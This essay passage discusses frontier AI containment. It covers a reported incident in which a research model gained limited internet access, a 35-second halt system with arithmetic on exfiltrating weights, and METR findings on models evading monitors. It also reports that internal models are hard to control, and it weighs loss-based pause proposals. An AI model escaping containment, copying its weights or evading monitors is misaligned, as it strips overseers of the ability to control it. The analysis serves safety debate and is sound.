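Developers can sometimes contain an ability that they did not foresee. Disconnecting a computer from the internet blocks any attack that requires a connection, including ones nobody has thought of. Testing a model before release also lets developers discover unexpected abilities before the public can use them. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, found this year's cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and were able to withhold the methods.

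This only works if the laboratory is secure. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards that followed. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. It also requires a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe, and it reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release.

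Another new safeguard is a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Whether that is fast enough depends on what the model is doing. If it writes 100 tokens a second, it can produce up to 3,500 more before it stops, enough for many commands. Stealing a large model takes longer. Copying out a terabyte of weights at ten gigabits a second would take more than 13 minutes, so an immediate order would interrupt the theft near the beginning.

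But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and a person or program must first notice that something is wrong. METR's *Notes* contain mixed evidence about automated monitors. In August 2025, Vincent Cheng and Thomas Kwa found that models from three leading companies struggled to evade them. Two months later, Cheng, Kwa and Neev Parikh reported that small models could learn to evade monitors larger than themselves. Both results are old for this field. In September 2026, other METR researchers described a monitor that blocks individual actions during tests. They also described the gaps in the evidence that it works.

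The September pause is evidence for both sides. The barriers failed at one of the companies with the most experience building them, but the company noticed, stopped its most valuable work for 11 days and changed its methods. The model gained only limited access, so the episode does not show what would have happened with a more capable system that was trying to stay hidden.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. According to the report, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and the unreleased models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

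OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An internal model may work close to the company's own code, and perhaps to the systems that hold its weights, and fewer outsiders can examine it. The employees' doubts do not prove that the models are uncontrollable, but employees are best placed to know, and neither company dismissed the concern in its reply.

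These developers have been warned that they could lose control of one of these models. If they do, the cause will be inadequate barriers or a decision to continue despite the risk, more than a failure to foresee it. Competition makes such a decision more likely, because a company that stops alone may lose its lead.

### Going more slowly

Pachocki's proposal is partly a response to this problem. Companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would go past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Developers would not have to predict which ability comes next, because they would stop at intervals to check what their models can do.

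Loss has practical drawbacks as a limit. Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Suppose two models compress a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.90 and about 1.13. Each company could still have a limit on its own scale. Lorica reports two further objections from Anthropic. Companies that could not improve their pretraining would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the pause to find better training methods, then advance faster once it ended.

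Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models with public weights, scores on Epoch's index rise about 52% as fast at fixed pretraining loss as they do at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if companies put all their effort into the methods still open to them. Developers would still have to find each new ability, but they would have about twice as long to do so before the next one appeared.
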